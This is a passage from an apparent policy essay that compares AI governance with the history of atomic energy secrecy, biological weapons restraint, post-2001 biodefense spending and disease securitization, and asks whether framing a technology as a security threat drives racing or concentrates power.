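Several of these findings were built into the game. Its designers set out to simulate a race, and they wrote the rules so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early. Three people designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and interpreted the results, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, so the China that took safety seriously in the game largely reflected Western ideas of China. No sessions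 were listed as hosted by a government or military body, though the hosts of three were listed only as "other".

A model can show what follows from its assumptions, and a game can show how its players reason under its rules. Neither method has yet been used to test whether framing AI as a fight for national survival against a rival makes people race, but a game could do this. Facilitators could randomly assign groups to one of two briefings with the same facts and rules, one using that framing and the other presenting AI as a danger to both countries. They could then compare how much each group spent on safety, how often it broke agreements and whether any team chose to wait.

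## Atomic energy: civilian control and secrecy

The United States built the atomic bomb in secret under its Army, then handed atomic energy to a civilian commission in 1946. Officials at the time believed that the new technology affected the nation's survival, a situation that models and wargames can only simulate. This history complicates the argument against treating a technology as a security matter, because the military lost formal authority just as the Cold War was starting. But the law that transferred authority to civilians also imposed stricter secrecy than Congress had ever enacted.

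### Who decided during the war

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government took any interest in doing so. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the controls on nuclear information, describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, tried from February 1939 to stop colleagues from publishing fission research that Germany might use. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June, eighteen months before the United States entered the war, a committee of physicists was reviewing papers before journals printed them.

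Civilians also introduced compartmentalization, the rule that each person learns only what their task requires. The National Defense Research Committee, a body of leading scientists and administrators, adopted it in 1940, partly to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The rule fits the Paris School's emphasis on routine.

The audience for the decision to build the bomb was essentially President Franklin Roosevelt. On October 9, 1941, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's military research, briefed Roosevelt and his vice president. Roosevelt decided to speed up the work and set up a small policy group that included Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff. The Army took charge the following June. Congress approved about $2 billion for the project, though only a few of its leaders knew what the money was for. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating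 war spending, dropped an inquiry into the project at Stimson's request.

Truman received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb on April 25, 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) quote Secretary of War Stimson's memo for that meeting, which warned that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed." Stimson was therefore describing a danger to more than the nation before anyone had tested the bomb. He later urged Truman to approach Moscow directly about controlling it, so defense officials do not always think only about beating a rival. A group of Chicago scientists with less influence proposed demonstrating the bomb before using it on a city, but Stimson's advisers rejected the idea.

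Secrecy didn't always speed up the American bomb project. Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentalization had kept the Americans from realizing in 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who shared information more freely, worked it out and told them in 1941. Szilard thought that without the delay, the bomb would most likely have been ready before the invasion of Europe. He disliked the Army's methods, but *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* offers some support for his complaint. The Navy had a pilot plant for enriching uranium by 1942, and the Army's project didn't use the method until 1944.

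A second example concerns safety. Workers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee reportedly learned about the danger of an accidental chain reaction in their uranium solutions only because a scientist from Los Alamos happened to visit. Later measurements suggested that the original equipment would have been safe anyway.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also justified compartmentalization by arguing that scientists who saw the whole project would neglect their own jobs. His deputy later wrote that such secrecy was "essential to avoid interference" with a command of that kind. The secrecy therefore protected the Army from other parts of the American government as well as from foreign spies.

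### The fight over the postwar law

Lawyers in the War Department drafted the first bill for peacetime control, the May–Johnson bill, drawing on an earlier draft by Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard. According to *Introduction of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Garisto, 2021), the bill, introduced in October 1945, would have put a commission of military and civilian experts in charge of all forms of atomic energy.

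Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable, but many of their colleagues at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to military control and to penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Oppenheimer's support was lukewarm. In TIME's *Terribly More Terrible*, he accepts some secrecy but calls scientists' gossip "the lifeblood of physics". The opponents formed groups, which Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004) calls the Atomic Scientists' Movement, and campaigned for civilian control at home and some form of international control. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill, and Truman withdrew his support for it.

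Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat, then led daily hearings and introduced a substitute bill on December 20. Groves thought it gave the military too little influence and had weak security provisions, and he opposed civilian custody of the weapons. But according to TIME's *All Over Again*, the senators agreed with him that the United States should keep the atomic secret, although scientists insisted that there was no secret to keep. They disagreed about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

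McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. A witness warned that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion". After news of Soviet atomic espionage in Canada and the United States arrived early in 1946, Congress dropped the distinction and restricted both. The physicist Wendell Furry, who had lobbied for complete civilian control, called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

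Congress had accepted secrecy as an extraordinary measure but rejected military rule. A theory that treats the two as a package would miss this. The debate was also open, even though everyone involved thought atomic weapons bore on national survival. Opponents testified, organized and defeated the War Department's bill, but the law that came out of the debate made later public debate much harder.

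### Secret from birth

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission took over the Army's plants, laboratories and bombs. It also owned all fissionable material in the country, even if a private researcher had produced it.

The act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data were secret from the moment they existed, so officials came to call them "born classified", and they stayed secret unless the commission judged them harmless and released them. Under the ordinary system, information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Under the act, even a professor with no government funding who thought of a better way to enrich uranium could not legally have told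 a colleague who lacked clearance.

The penalties were harsher in one respect than those scientists had condemned in the May–Johnson bill. Someone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation also had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who wanted access before they could receive it.

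*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reports that in March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped *The Progressive* from publishing another hydrogen bomb article, but dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

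Other parts of the act favored openness. Before the commission could license a commercial use of atomic energy, it had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. Congress then had 90 days in session to respond. The act therefore opened decisions about commercial uses to public scrutiny, though it kept secret much of the technical information needed to judge them. Under a similar rule for AI, legislators would consider each new kind of product before a company could sell it.

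### What civilian control changed

The law made all peaceful aims subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". A military officer headed the commission's weapons division, and the commission had to inform and consult a Military Liaison Committee on anything the committee considered relevant to military applications. The committee could not veto the commission's decisions, but it could appeal them to the secretary of war or of the navy, who could refer the matter to the president.

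The president had to approve bomb production at least once a year and could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. In 1948 Truman refused to transfer the stockpile to military custody, so the commission kept the bombs, though most of them passed to the armed forces during the 1950s.

Civilian control had much less effect on the commission's main business, which was making nuclear weapons. David Lilienthal, its first chairman, wanted to make peaceful uses a high priority, but Wikipedia's *United States Atomic Energy Commission* notes that coal was cheap and electric companies weren't interested. The US nuclear stockpile grew from nine weapons in 1946 to about 1,700 in 1954.

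The act also gave Congress a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and all atomic energy bills went to it. Its 18 members thus gained unusual knowledge and power, while the other 513 legislators depended on what the committee reported. The committee did not restrain weapons work, and McMahon, who had won the fight for civilian control, urged Truman to build the hydrogen bomb.

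The decision to build the hydrogen bomb is the best evidence that civilians can make the same choices as soldiers, in the same secrecy. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The public first heard about the question that November, when Senator Edwin Johnson, a sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, let it slip on television. Truman announced in January 1950 that he would go ahead, after very little public debate. He was an elected civilian, and most of the secret debate had also been among civilians.

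Oppenheimer's advice later counted against him. In spring 1954 the commission held a closed hearing on his security clearance. The government's lawyer used classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one, citing his character and associations. A civilian agency, applying a test in a civilian law, had shut out the country's best-known adviser on nuclear weapons after he gave unwelcome advice, and others very likely learned that the same could happen to them. In 2022 the secretary of energy voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

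Two months after the commissioners' vote, the U.S. Congress replaced the 1946 act with one that had a section on hearings and judicial review for licenses. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* attributes the change mainly to companies that wanted to build reactors and to President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, which offered nuclear technology to friendly countries. Officials had been able to release restricted data only if this would not adversely affect national security, but the new act required them to avoid "undue risk", which let them weigh benefits against dangers. This was a partial desecuritization, since security became one consideration among several for reactors, while weapons information was still classified from the moment it was created.

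### The attempt at international control

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson published a plan written largely by Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and three other consultants. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. Countries could operate only the safer facilities. The report rejected inspection alone as a safeguard, because inspectors would have to judge whether a reactor's owner secretly intended to build bombs. Under the plan, a government would break the rules just by opening its own uranium mine, which would give other governments time to react.

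In June, Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added "swift and sure" punishment for violators and demanded that no country be able to veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed banning the bomb first, destroying existing stocks within three months and arranging controls separately. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan came to nothing.

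Sears regarded this as a macrosecuritization failure. Scientists and some officials had presented the bomb as a danger to humanity, but the national security view prevailed in both Washington and Moscow because the balance of power was unstable, the scientists and officials had limited influence, and leaders were suspicious. American actions provide some evidence for this. Baruch's change to the veto made a Soviet refusal more likely, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

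The rival explanation is that Joseph Stalin would have refused any plan. He had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima and long before Baruch spoke. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway argues that Stalin thought the American weapon had upset the balance of power and wanted his own to restore it. Even the original plan required him to admit foreign managers to a closed country and give up building a bomb that the Americans already knew how to build. TIME's *In a Locked Room* reports that in 1945, before any formal offer, American senators doubted he would accept inspection.

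Stalin's early decision is strong evidence that different American language would not have prevented the Soviet program. It doesn't show that the later race had to be as large as it was, or that a better offer would have been pointless. The two explanations also overlap, since Stalin put the survival of his state first. But he reacted mainly to a bomb that the United States had already built and used.

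A third explanation is that the two sides disagreed about who should take the first risk, which requires no misunderstanding by either. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that new technologies are hard to regulate internationally because their effects are uncertain and countries differ in what they can build. In 1946 the United States, which had the bomb, wanted controls before disarmament, while the Soviet Union, which didn't, wanted disarmament first. They could have held these positions even if both believed that atomic war would be a catastrophe.

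### How the bomb became hard to give up

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, also explains why nuclear weapons still exist. It begins with the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can still change course while a technology is new but don't yet agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, institutions have grown up around the technology and it is hard to abandon. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* describes Truman as only half persuaded by the case for international control and says Stalin seems never to have considered it.

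The second part of the mechanism concerns who gets the benefits. Many people think nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer, at the price of a far worse war if it ever fails. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. The chance of at least one failure in t years is

1 − 0.99ᵗ

which is about 8 percent over an eight-year presidency and about 63 percent over a century. A president could reasonably judge that deterrence is worth the gamble, and so could every successor. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, makes a similar argument and calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", because the people alive now get most of the benefit and later generations bear much of the risk.

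The claim that nuclear war must eventually happen depends on the yearly risk not steadily falling. If governments halved a 1 percent risk every ten years, the chance of war would stay below 20 percent however long they kept the weapons. But even if war is not certain, leaders who cared about everyone now alive, and never mentioned a rival, could still leave the danger to their successors, which weakens the case against security language. Surveys cited in the forum summary found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, yet few named it as one of their country's biggest problems.

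Delay does not make agreement easier, on this view or on Rabitz's. According to a summary of his work from the British International Studies Association (BISA), the nuclear agreements of the 1980s and 1990s closely mirrored arrangements from the 1960s and 1970s. Regulators who find it too early to agree on rules for a new technology may later find that they can change little.

### Secrecy and democracy

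In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl compared leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to experts with "guardianship", Plato's idea that a trained elite should rule. Dahl accepted that strategists know more than voters about missiles, but denied that this qualifies them to make the moral judgment of how many deaths a country should risk for its independence. Secrecy makes the problem worse because citizens can't tell whether the experts have gone beyond their expertise. Elected presidents chose the commissioners, so the system was not pure guardianship, but voters could not hold a president to account for choices they had never heard of.

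Elaine Scarry goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the American Constitution. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but a president can order a launch alone and within minutes. In her view, the weapon itself removes the public from the decision, so publishing more documents would not help. One difficulty for her argument is that the arrangement she calls monarchy began partly as a restraint on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another bomb without his express approval. This kept the decision from generals, though presidential control still leaves Congress out.

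In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein treats nuclear secrecy as something Americans kept arguing over and changing. Scientists helped invent it, and officials inside the commission sometimes tried to loosen it. He also doubts that "the secret" was ever a single thing a spy could carry away. Groves's 1945 testimony supports this doubt, because he described making a bomb as easier than getting the uranium or plutonium to put in it. If so, guarding enrichment plants and uranium protected the country more than censoring physicists did.

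Some of the secrets do seem to have mattered. In 1940 American scientists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. They might have corrected the mistake if they had read the American result. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium in plants that are much easier to hide than older ones. That probably closed off one source of the technology, though Pakistan later obtained centrifuge designs from the Netherlands.

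Secrecy also hurt nonproliferation. The 1946 act cut off Britain, a wartime partner, which then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. But the greater openness of Atoms for Peace aided proliferation too, because the United States supplied heavy water for the Canadian-built reactor that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974.

Officials also withheld information that would have been of no use to a foreign power. In a 1947 memo, the commission told staff to withhold documents on human radiation experiments if they might adversely affect public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The memo was also secret, so the public could not assess its reasons at the time. President Bill Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments published its findings about this only in 1995.

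Although the United States and the Soviet Union saw each other as mortal enemies, both found it in their national interest to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1968, more than twenty years after the Baruch Plan, they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred most countries from acquiring the bomb but let the two powers keep their own arsenals. President John F. Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, partly because of the treaty and partly because alliances and cost discouraged governments from building them.

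### How far the comparison goes

The atomic bomb was a government program from 1942 onward. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* points out that for many years almost all American atomic information originated in government facilities, whereas private firms developed most other defense technology and the government had to classify it afterward. AI resembles the privately developed technology. A rule that made new AI research secret as soon as it was created would apply to companies, universities and hobbyists who have never worked for the state.

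Atomic energy was also unusually easy to control because it depended on scarce material. A country that learned how a bomb works still needed uranium and an enormous industrial plant to build one, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only computers to run them. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but they have many ordinary uses. Keeping weights secret might therefore protect more than secrecy did in nuclear physics, while controlling materials would protect less.

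Atomic energy was also a weapon before it was a commercial product. Most Americans first heard of it when the United States bombed Hiroshima, and in 1946 Congress could nationalize the whole field without taking a product away from anyone. By 1954, companies hoping to build reactors had helped to loosen the law. AI reached the public as a consumer product, so a government that wanted to copy the 1946 act would immediately face opposition from companies and from millions of people already using the technology it proposed to restrict.

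## Biological weapons and biodefense

In 1972, a quarter century into the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons, though they had failed to agree on atomic energy in 1946. Governments have also treated disease as a security matter when the main threat was not a rival state, as the UN Security Council did with AIDS in 2000 and the United States did after the anthrax mailings of 2001. These later cases help show whether describing a threat in security terms shifts decisions to military and intelligence agencies, whatever the threat is.

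### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. He added toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile but continued defensive research.

The decision came from inside the security establishment. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in 1969, and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, ran it. Laird wanted to end the program, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons. The president's science advisers recommended giving the weapons up, as did Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser.

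*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the American biological weapons program, reports that Nixon stopped the work just as 25 years of effort had paid off. This undercuts the common explanation that he stopped it because the weapons were useless. Success was itself a problem because biological weapons are cheap, and each American advance showed poorer countries that they could kill on a mass scale without building an atomic bomb. The United States could already deter a biological attack with its large nuclear arsenal, so it had little to gain from proving that the weapons worked.

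This was national security reasoning, and it also made people in other countries safer, a clear example of the positive linkage that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe. Nixon's speech also appealed to humanity, warning of global epidemics and harm to future generations. Because the two frames appeared together, the episode doesn't cleanly separate their effects.

In the same announcement, Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept the country's chemical weapons, renouncing only their first use. This is a better comparison because the president, the rival and the audience were the same for both decisions. American commanders expected chemical weapons to be more useful on a battlefield and worried about Soviet stocks of them, and a treaty banning them was not signed until 1993. The military value of a weapon probably mattered more than how anyone described it.

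Restraint based on national interest can also end if that interest changes. A Hoover Institution paper warns that gene editing might one day let attackers aim a disease at particular people or groups, which would undermine one of Nixon's three reasons for ending the US offensive biological weapons program.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had ended its offensive program in the 1950s, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, then dropped the demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents except for protective or other peaceful purposes.

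Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that disarmament came before the treaty. Britain and the United States did disarm first, although Britain proposed a treaty a year before Nixon's decision. But the claim is wrong for the Soviet Union, which never dismantled its program.

The convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had refused to accept such a veto in 1946, but American officials could be more relaxed about biological weapons because they had already decided to do without them, and Soviet cheating, though dangerous, would not give them a reason to want the weapons back.

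The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. Soon after signing it, the Soviets set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid part of a weapons program employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's claim to have ended the American program and assumed the Americans had just hidden their work better.

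Visible restraint may not calm a rival. The United States destroyed its biological weapons and announced that it had done so, but Soviet weapons scientists took this for a trick. Inspectors might have helped, but the Soviet government had refused them in 1946 and would probably have refused them again.

The United States did not resume making biological weapons, even in the 1980s, when its officials strongly suspected that the Soviet Union had a program. If the critics' argument about racing were right in this case, the United States would have joined the race, because its rival was already racing. American officials who thought constantly about national survival stayed out because they saw nothing to gain.

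### The money after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached US news organizations and the offices of two senators. The letters killed five people and sickened 17, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*. Spending on defense against biological weapons nearly quadrupled within a year. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008) and an earlier edition. The 2004–2006 row is approximate because it is the difference between the two editions' figures.

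| Fiscal year | All agencies | Health and Human Services | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,327 | 324 | 734 |
| 2002 | 4,970 | 2,980 | 1,046 |
| 2003 | 5,604 | 4,035 | 1,053 |
| 2004–2006, all three years | about 23,400 | about 11,900 | about 4,200 |
| 2007 | 6,228 | 4,063 | 1,447 |
| 2008 (estimate) | 6,459 | 3,999 | 1,677 |
| 2009 (request) | 8,973 | 4,171 | 1,723 |

In 2001 the Defense Department had 55 percent of biodefense money and the Department of Health and Human Services had 24 percent. By 2003 Defense had 19 percent and Health and Human Services had 72 percent. Biological attack had been securitized as clearly as any threat, yet most of the new money went to civilians. A biological attack creates a need for vaccines, drugs and hospital beds, which soldiers mostly don't provide. Which agencies gain when an issue is treated as a security threat seems to depend at least as much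 on what the response requires as on whether the threat comes from an enemy.

Money is only a rough measure of authority, though. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 funded purchases of drugs and vaccines against biological attacks, but the health department could buy a product only after the Department of Homeland Security had declared the agent it targeted a material threat.

The term "biodefense" is also loosely defined. Franco and Sell put the 2013 civilian biodefense budget at $5.54 billion, of which only $574 million went to programs with no other purpose. The rest also paid for work such as infectious disease research and hospital preparedness. Sell and Watson (2013) leave out programs that serve only soldiers, so counts like theirs can't show how much funding goes to civilian rather than military programs. According to *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*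 (Watson and Watson, 2017), neither Congress nor the White House budget office tracks health security spending as a whole.

### More laboratories, and nobody counting

The money built high-containment laboratories (biosafety levels 3 and 4), where staff handle agents such as anthrax and Ebola behind sealed doors and filtered or controlled airflow. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 415 level-3 laboratories registered with the health department's program for dangerous agents in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. Universities added the most, going from 120 to 474. Five institutions ran level-4 laboratories in 2004, and GAO expected the number of such laboratories to rise from seven to 13 once construction was complete.

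The number of people cleared to handle the listed agents grew much more slowly, by 24 percent, from 8,335 in 2004 to 10,365 in 2008. GAO had no comparable figures from before 2004, so the count excludes any change in the first two years of the boom. One laboratory in the count could also be a single room or a whole suite, depending on how each institution described itself.

The emergency laws of 2001 and 2002 gave security agencies a role in controlling dangerous biological agents. The laws made it a crime for certain people, including some foreigners and anyone with a serious criminal record, to receive the listed agents. The FBI had to check everyone who wanted access, much as it did for atomic secrets. But the health and agriculture departments wrote the lists, registered the laboratories and inspected them.

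GAO found that no one was in charge of the whole effort. Each agency had built what it thought it needed and could get money for, and none was responsible for judging the total risk. The emergency spread power across a dozen agencies, although securitization theory suggests that emergencies concentrate it. Even so, the result was a fast expansion that nobody had weighed against the alternatives.

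Terrorism explains only part of the growth in high-containment laboratories. Rhodes (2007), in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, told Congress that the expansion was partly a response to the global spread of new infectious diseases. GAO later dated the start of the expansion to the 1990s, and the 2001 anthrax letters sped it up.

### The attack from inside

In August 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the letters alone. The New York Sun's *Documents, Feds* reports that he had killed himself the week before, as investigators closed in. The case therefore never went to trial. The Department of Justice reached the same conclusion as the FBI when it closed the investigation in 2010.

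The evidence included a genetic match between the spores in the letters and those in RMR-1029, a flask in Ivins's custody. A National Academies committee reviewed the science and stressed that the strength of the match was hard to quantify. The match also can't show who took spores from the flask, and colleagues had access to it, so some doubt about Ivins's guilt is reasonable. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains why investigators had cleared an earlier suspect, Steven Hatfill, whom the press had linked to the case for years.

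If the FBI was right, the attack that set off the build-up came from the defense program itself. This kind of danger is central to the case against the program made in *Biohazard* (2009) by Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Edward Sylvester, a science journalist. They argue that the hurried search for countermeasures may have made a biological attack more likely. They think terrorists would struggle to carry out a large attack on their own, so the serious threat comes from states. In their view, every extra laboratory therefore adds a risk of accident or theft to protect against an improbable attack. They also say that a large, secretive program makes other countries suspicious and cooperation harder.

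The historian of science Susan Wright had raised the last point earlier, in *Taking Biodefense Too Far* (2004). Defensive research can require scientists to make the thing they want to defend against, and a foreign government can't easily tell why they made it. In September 2001, just before the letters, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study it, and that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ production plant to see whether terrorists could. In July of that year, the United States had rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention.

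The claim about insiders is partly right but overstated. Science News' *Book Review* summarizes Klotz and Sylvester as describing an exponential increase in people with access to dangerous material. GAO's figure, a 24 percent increase over four years, is far more modest. If each cleared person posed the same small risk, insider risk rose by about a quarter, which is worth worrying about but could be justified if the work produced enough benefit.

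### What the defenders say

Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity analyst whose arguments Klotz and Sylvester had criticized, responded in a review of their book, *Breeding Bio Insecurity* (Epstein 2010). He agrees that the laboratories wouldn't be worth the danger if bioterrorism were as implausible as they think, but he considers it more plausible. He argues that a terrorist group couldn't build a plant to make bomb-grade uranium but could carry out each individual step in making a biological weapon. The US intelligence agencies shared his worry. He compares the laboratories to armed police, whom most people accept despite the occasional wrongful shooting because the alternative is worse.

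Epstein also says Klotz and Sylvester were plainly wrong to call the program "mostly secret." Most of the research money went through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which does no classified work, and little of the rest was classified. This correction is important for anyone citing biodefense as an example of secrecy. Still, a few secret projects, like the copied bomb, could account for most of the suspicion abroad. Epstein thinks Klotz and Sylvester were right to single out a Homeland Security laboratory that studies future threats, since its work is close to the line between defense and weapons development.

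*The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports about $79 billion in civilian biodefense investment since 2001, with 11 new products added to the national emergency stockpile and another 80 in development. A stockpiled drug that nobody has needed is hard to value, but one smallpox vaccine that the government had paid to develop proved its worth because it was ready when mpox spread in 2022. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, public health laboratories also used biodefense money to buy equipment and hire staff, but the surge was brief.

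Experts disagree about whether biodefense took money from ordinary medicine. In a 2005 open letter, more than 700 microbiologists complained that NIH was favoring rare bioweapon agents over common germs. Epstein replies that Congress added the money to NIH's budget instead of taking it from existing programs. Both can be true, because new grants can draw scientists away from a field even if its funding isn't cut. Prevention received little funding, less than 2 percent of the total since 2001 according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's earlier count.

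No terrorist has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack in the United States since then. Klotz and Sylvester could cite this as a sign that the threat was small, and Epstein could cite it as a sign that the defenses worked, so it doesn't show which view is right.

### Who decided about the flu papers

A dispute in 2011 tested how open such research would stay. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person, and the two teams wanted to show that it could begin to spread more easily among people.

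That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that can only advise the government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. The World Health Organization (WHO) then convened a mostly scientific meeting that favored full publication. In March the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that spring and summer.

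The panel and the WHO group met behind closed doors, and flu researchers were well represented at the WHO meeting, so this was hardly a public decision. But the panel gave its reasons, its critics responded in journals and on the news, and no security agency had a veto. In 1950, the law would have made a comparable result in atomic physics secret as soon as it existed. The closest thing to legal compulsion in the flu case came from the Dutch government, which told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his paper abroad. The government was using an ordinary trade rule for security purposes, as the Paris School would expect.

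The pause also deserves attention because the scientists adopted it themselves, while officials were talking about bioterrorism. Here alarm slowed research down.

### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on a health issue, the spread of AIDS in Africa, with US Vice President Al Gore in the chair. In July it passed Resolution 1308, which warned that an unchecked epidemic could threaten stability and security. Its requests were modest and mostly concerned measures for peacekeepers, such as education and voluntary, confidential testing.

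In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, Stefan Elbe, an international relations scholar at the University of Sussex, weighs the benefits and harms of calling AIDS a security threat. Doing so could bring attention and money to a disease that rich governments had neglected. But it also pushed the response away from civil society and toward military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first because they matter most to security. Aid based on a donor's national interest could stop if that interest ends. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat also makes it harder to persuade people that those who carry it are ordinary neighbors. Elbe concludes that securitization theory offers no way to determine whether the benefits are worth the harms.

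Elbe has also argued for recognizing the security aspects of AIDS, partly because soldiers are at high risk of infection and spread the virus, so armies can help reduce transmission. Treating a disease as a security issue can therefore enlist an institution that contributes to the problem.

It is much less clear whether the dangers he describes came about. Rushton questions whether the UN ever securitized AIDS, since security did not become the main way its agencies talked about the disease. The large sums spent on AIDS are also hard to attribute to its framing as a security threat. In 2003 President Bush proposed $15 billion over five years for AIDS treatment and prevention abroad. He called it "a work of mercy," and a coordinator in the State Department ran it with the help of health agencies. Religious groups and AIDS activists had lobbied hard for such a program. Fear of unstable states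 may have won over some people these groups had not persuaded, but nobody can say how much of the money would have come without it.

Selgelid and Enemark raise a related difficulty in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*. Security measures can suspend people's rights, which may be a reason to reserve them for diseases that spread quickly. But that rule would exclude AIDS, which has killed tens of millions of people slowly.

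### Indonesia's flu samples

Bird flu is a clearer example of the harm that can come from treating disease as a security issue. In December 2006, Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, announced that Indonesia would stop sending H5N1 samples to the WHO, according to *Avian influenza, 'viral sovereignty', and the politics of health security in Indonesia* (2014). Other accounts date the halt to January 2007. The WHO's laboratories needed the samples to track the virus and prepare vaccines.

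*Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) traces the dispute partly to securitization. Fear of a pandemic led governments to rush to stockpile drugs and vaccines, which were in short supply. Poorer countries saw that they would be "losers" in this race and began to question what they received in return for their virus samples. Critics of AI policy seldom discuss this kind of race, in which states compete for protection rather than for a weapon.

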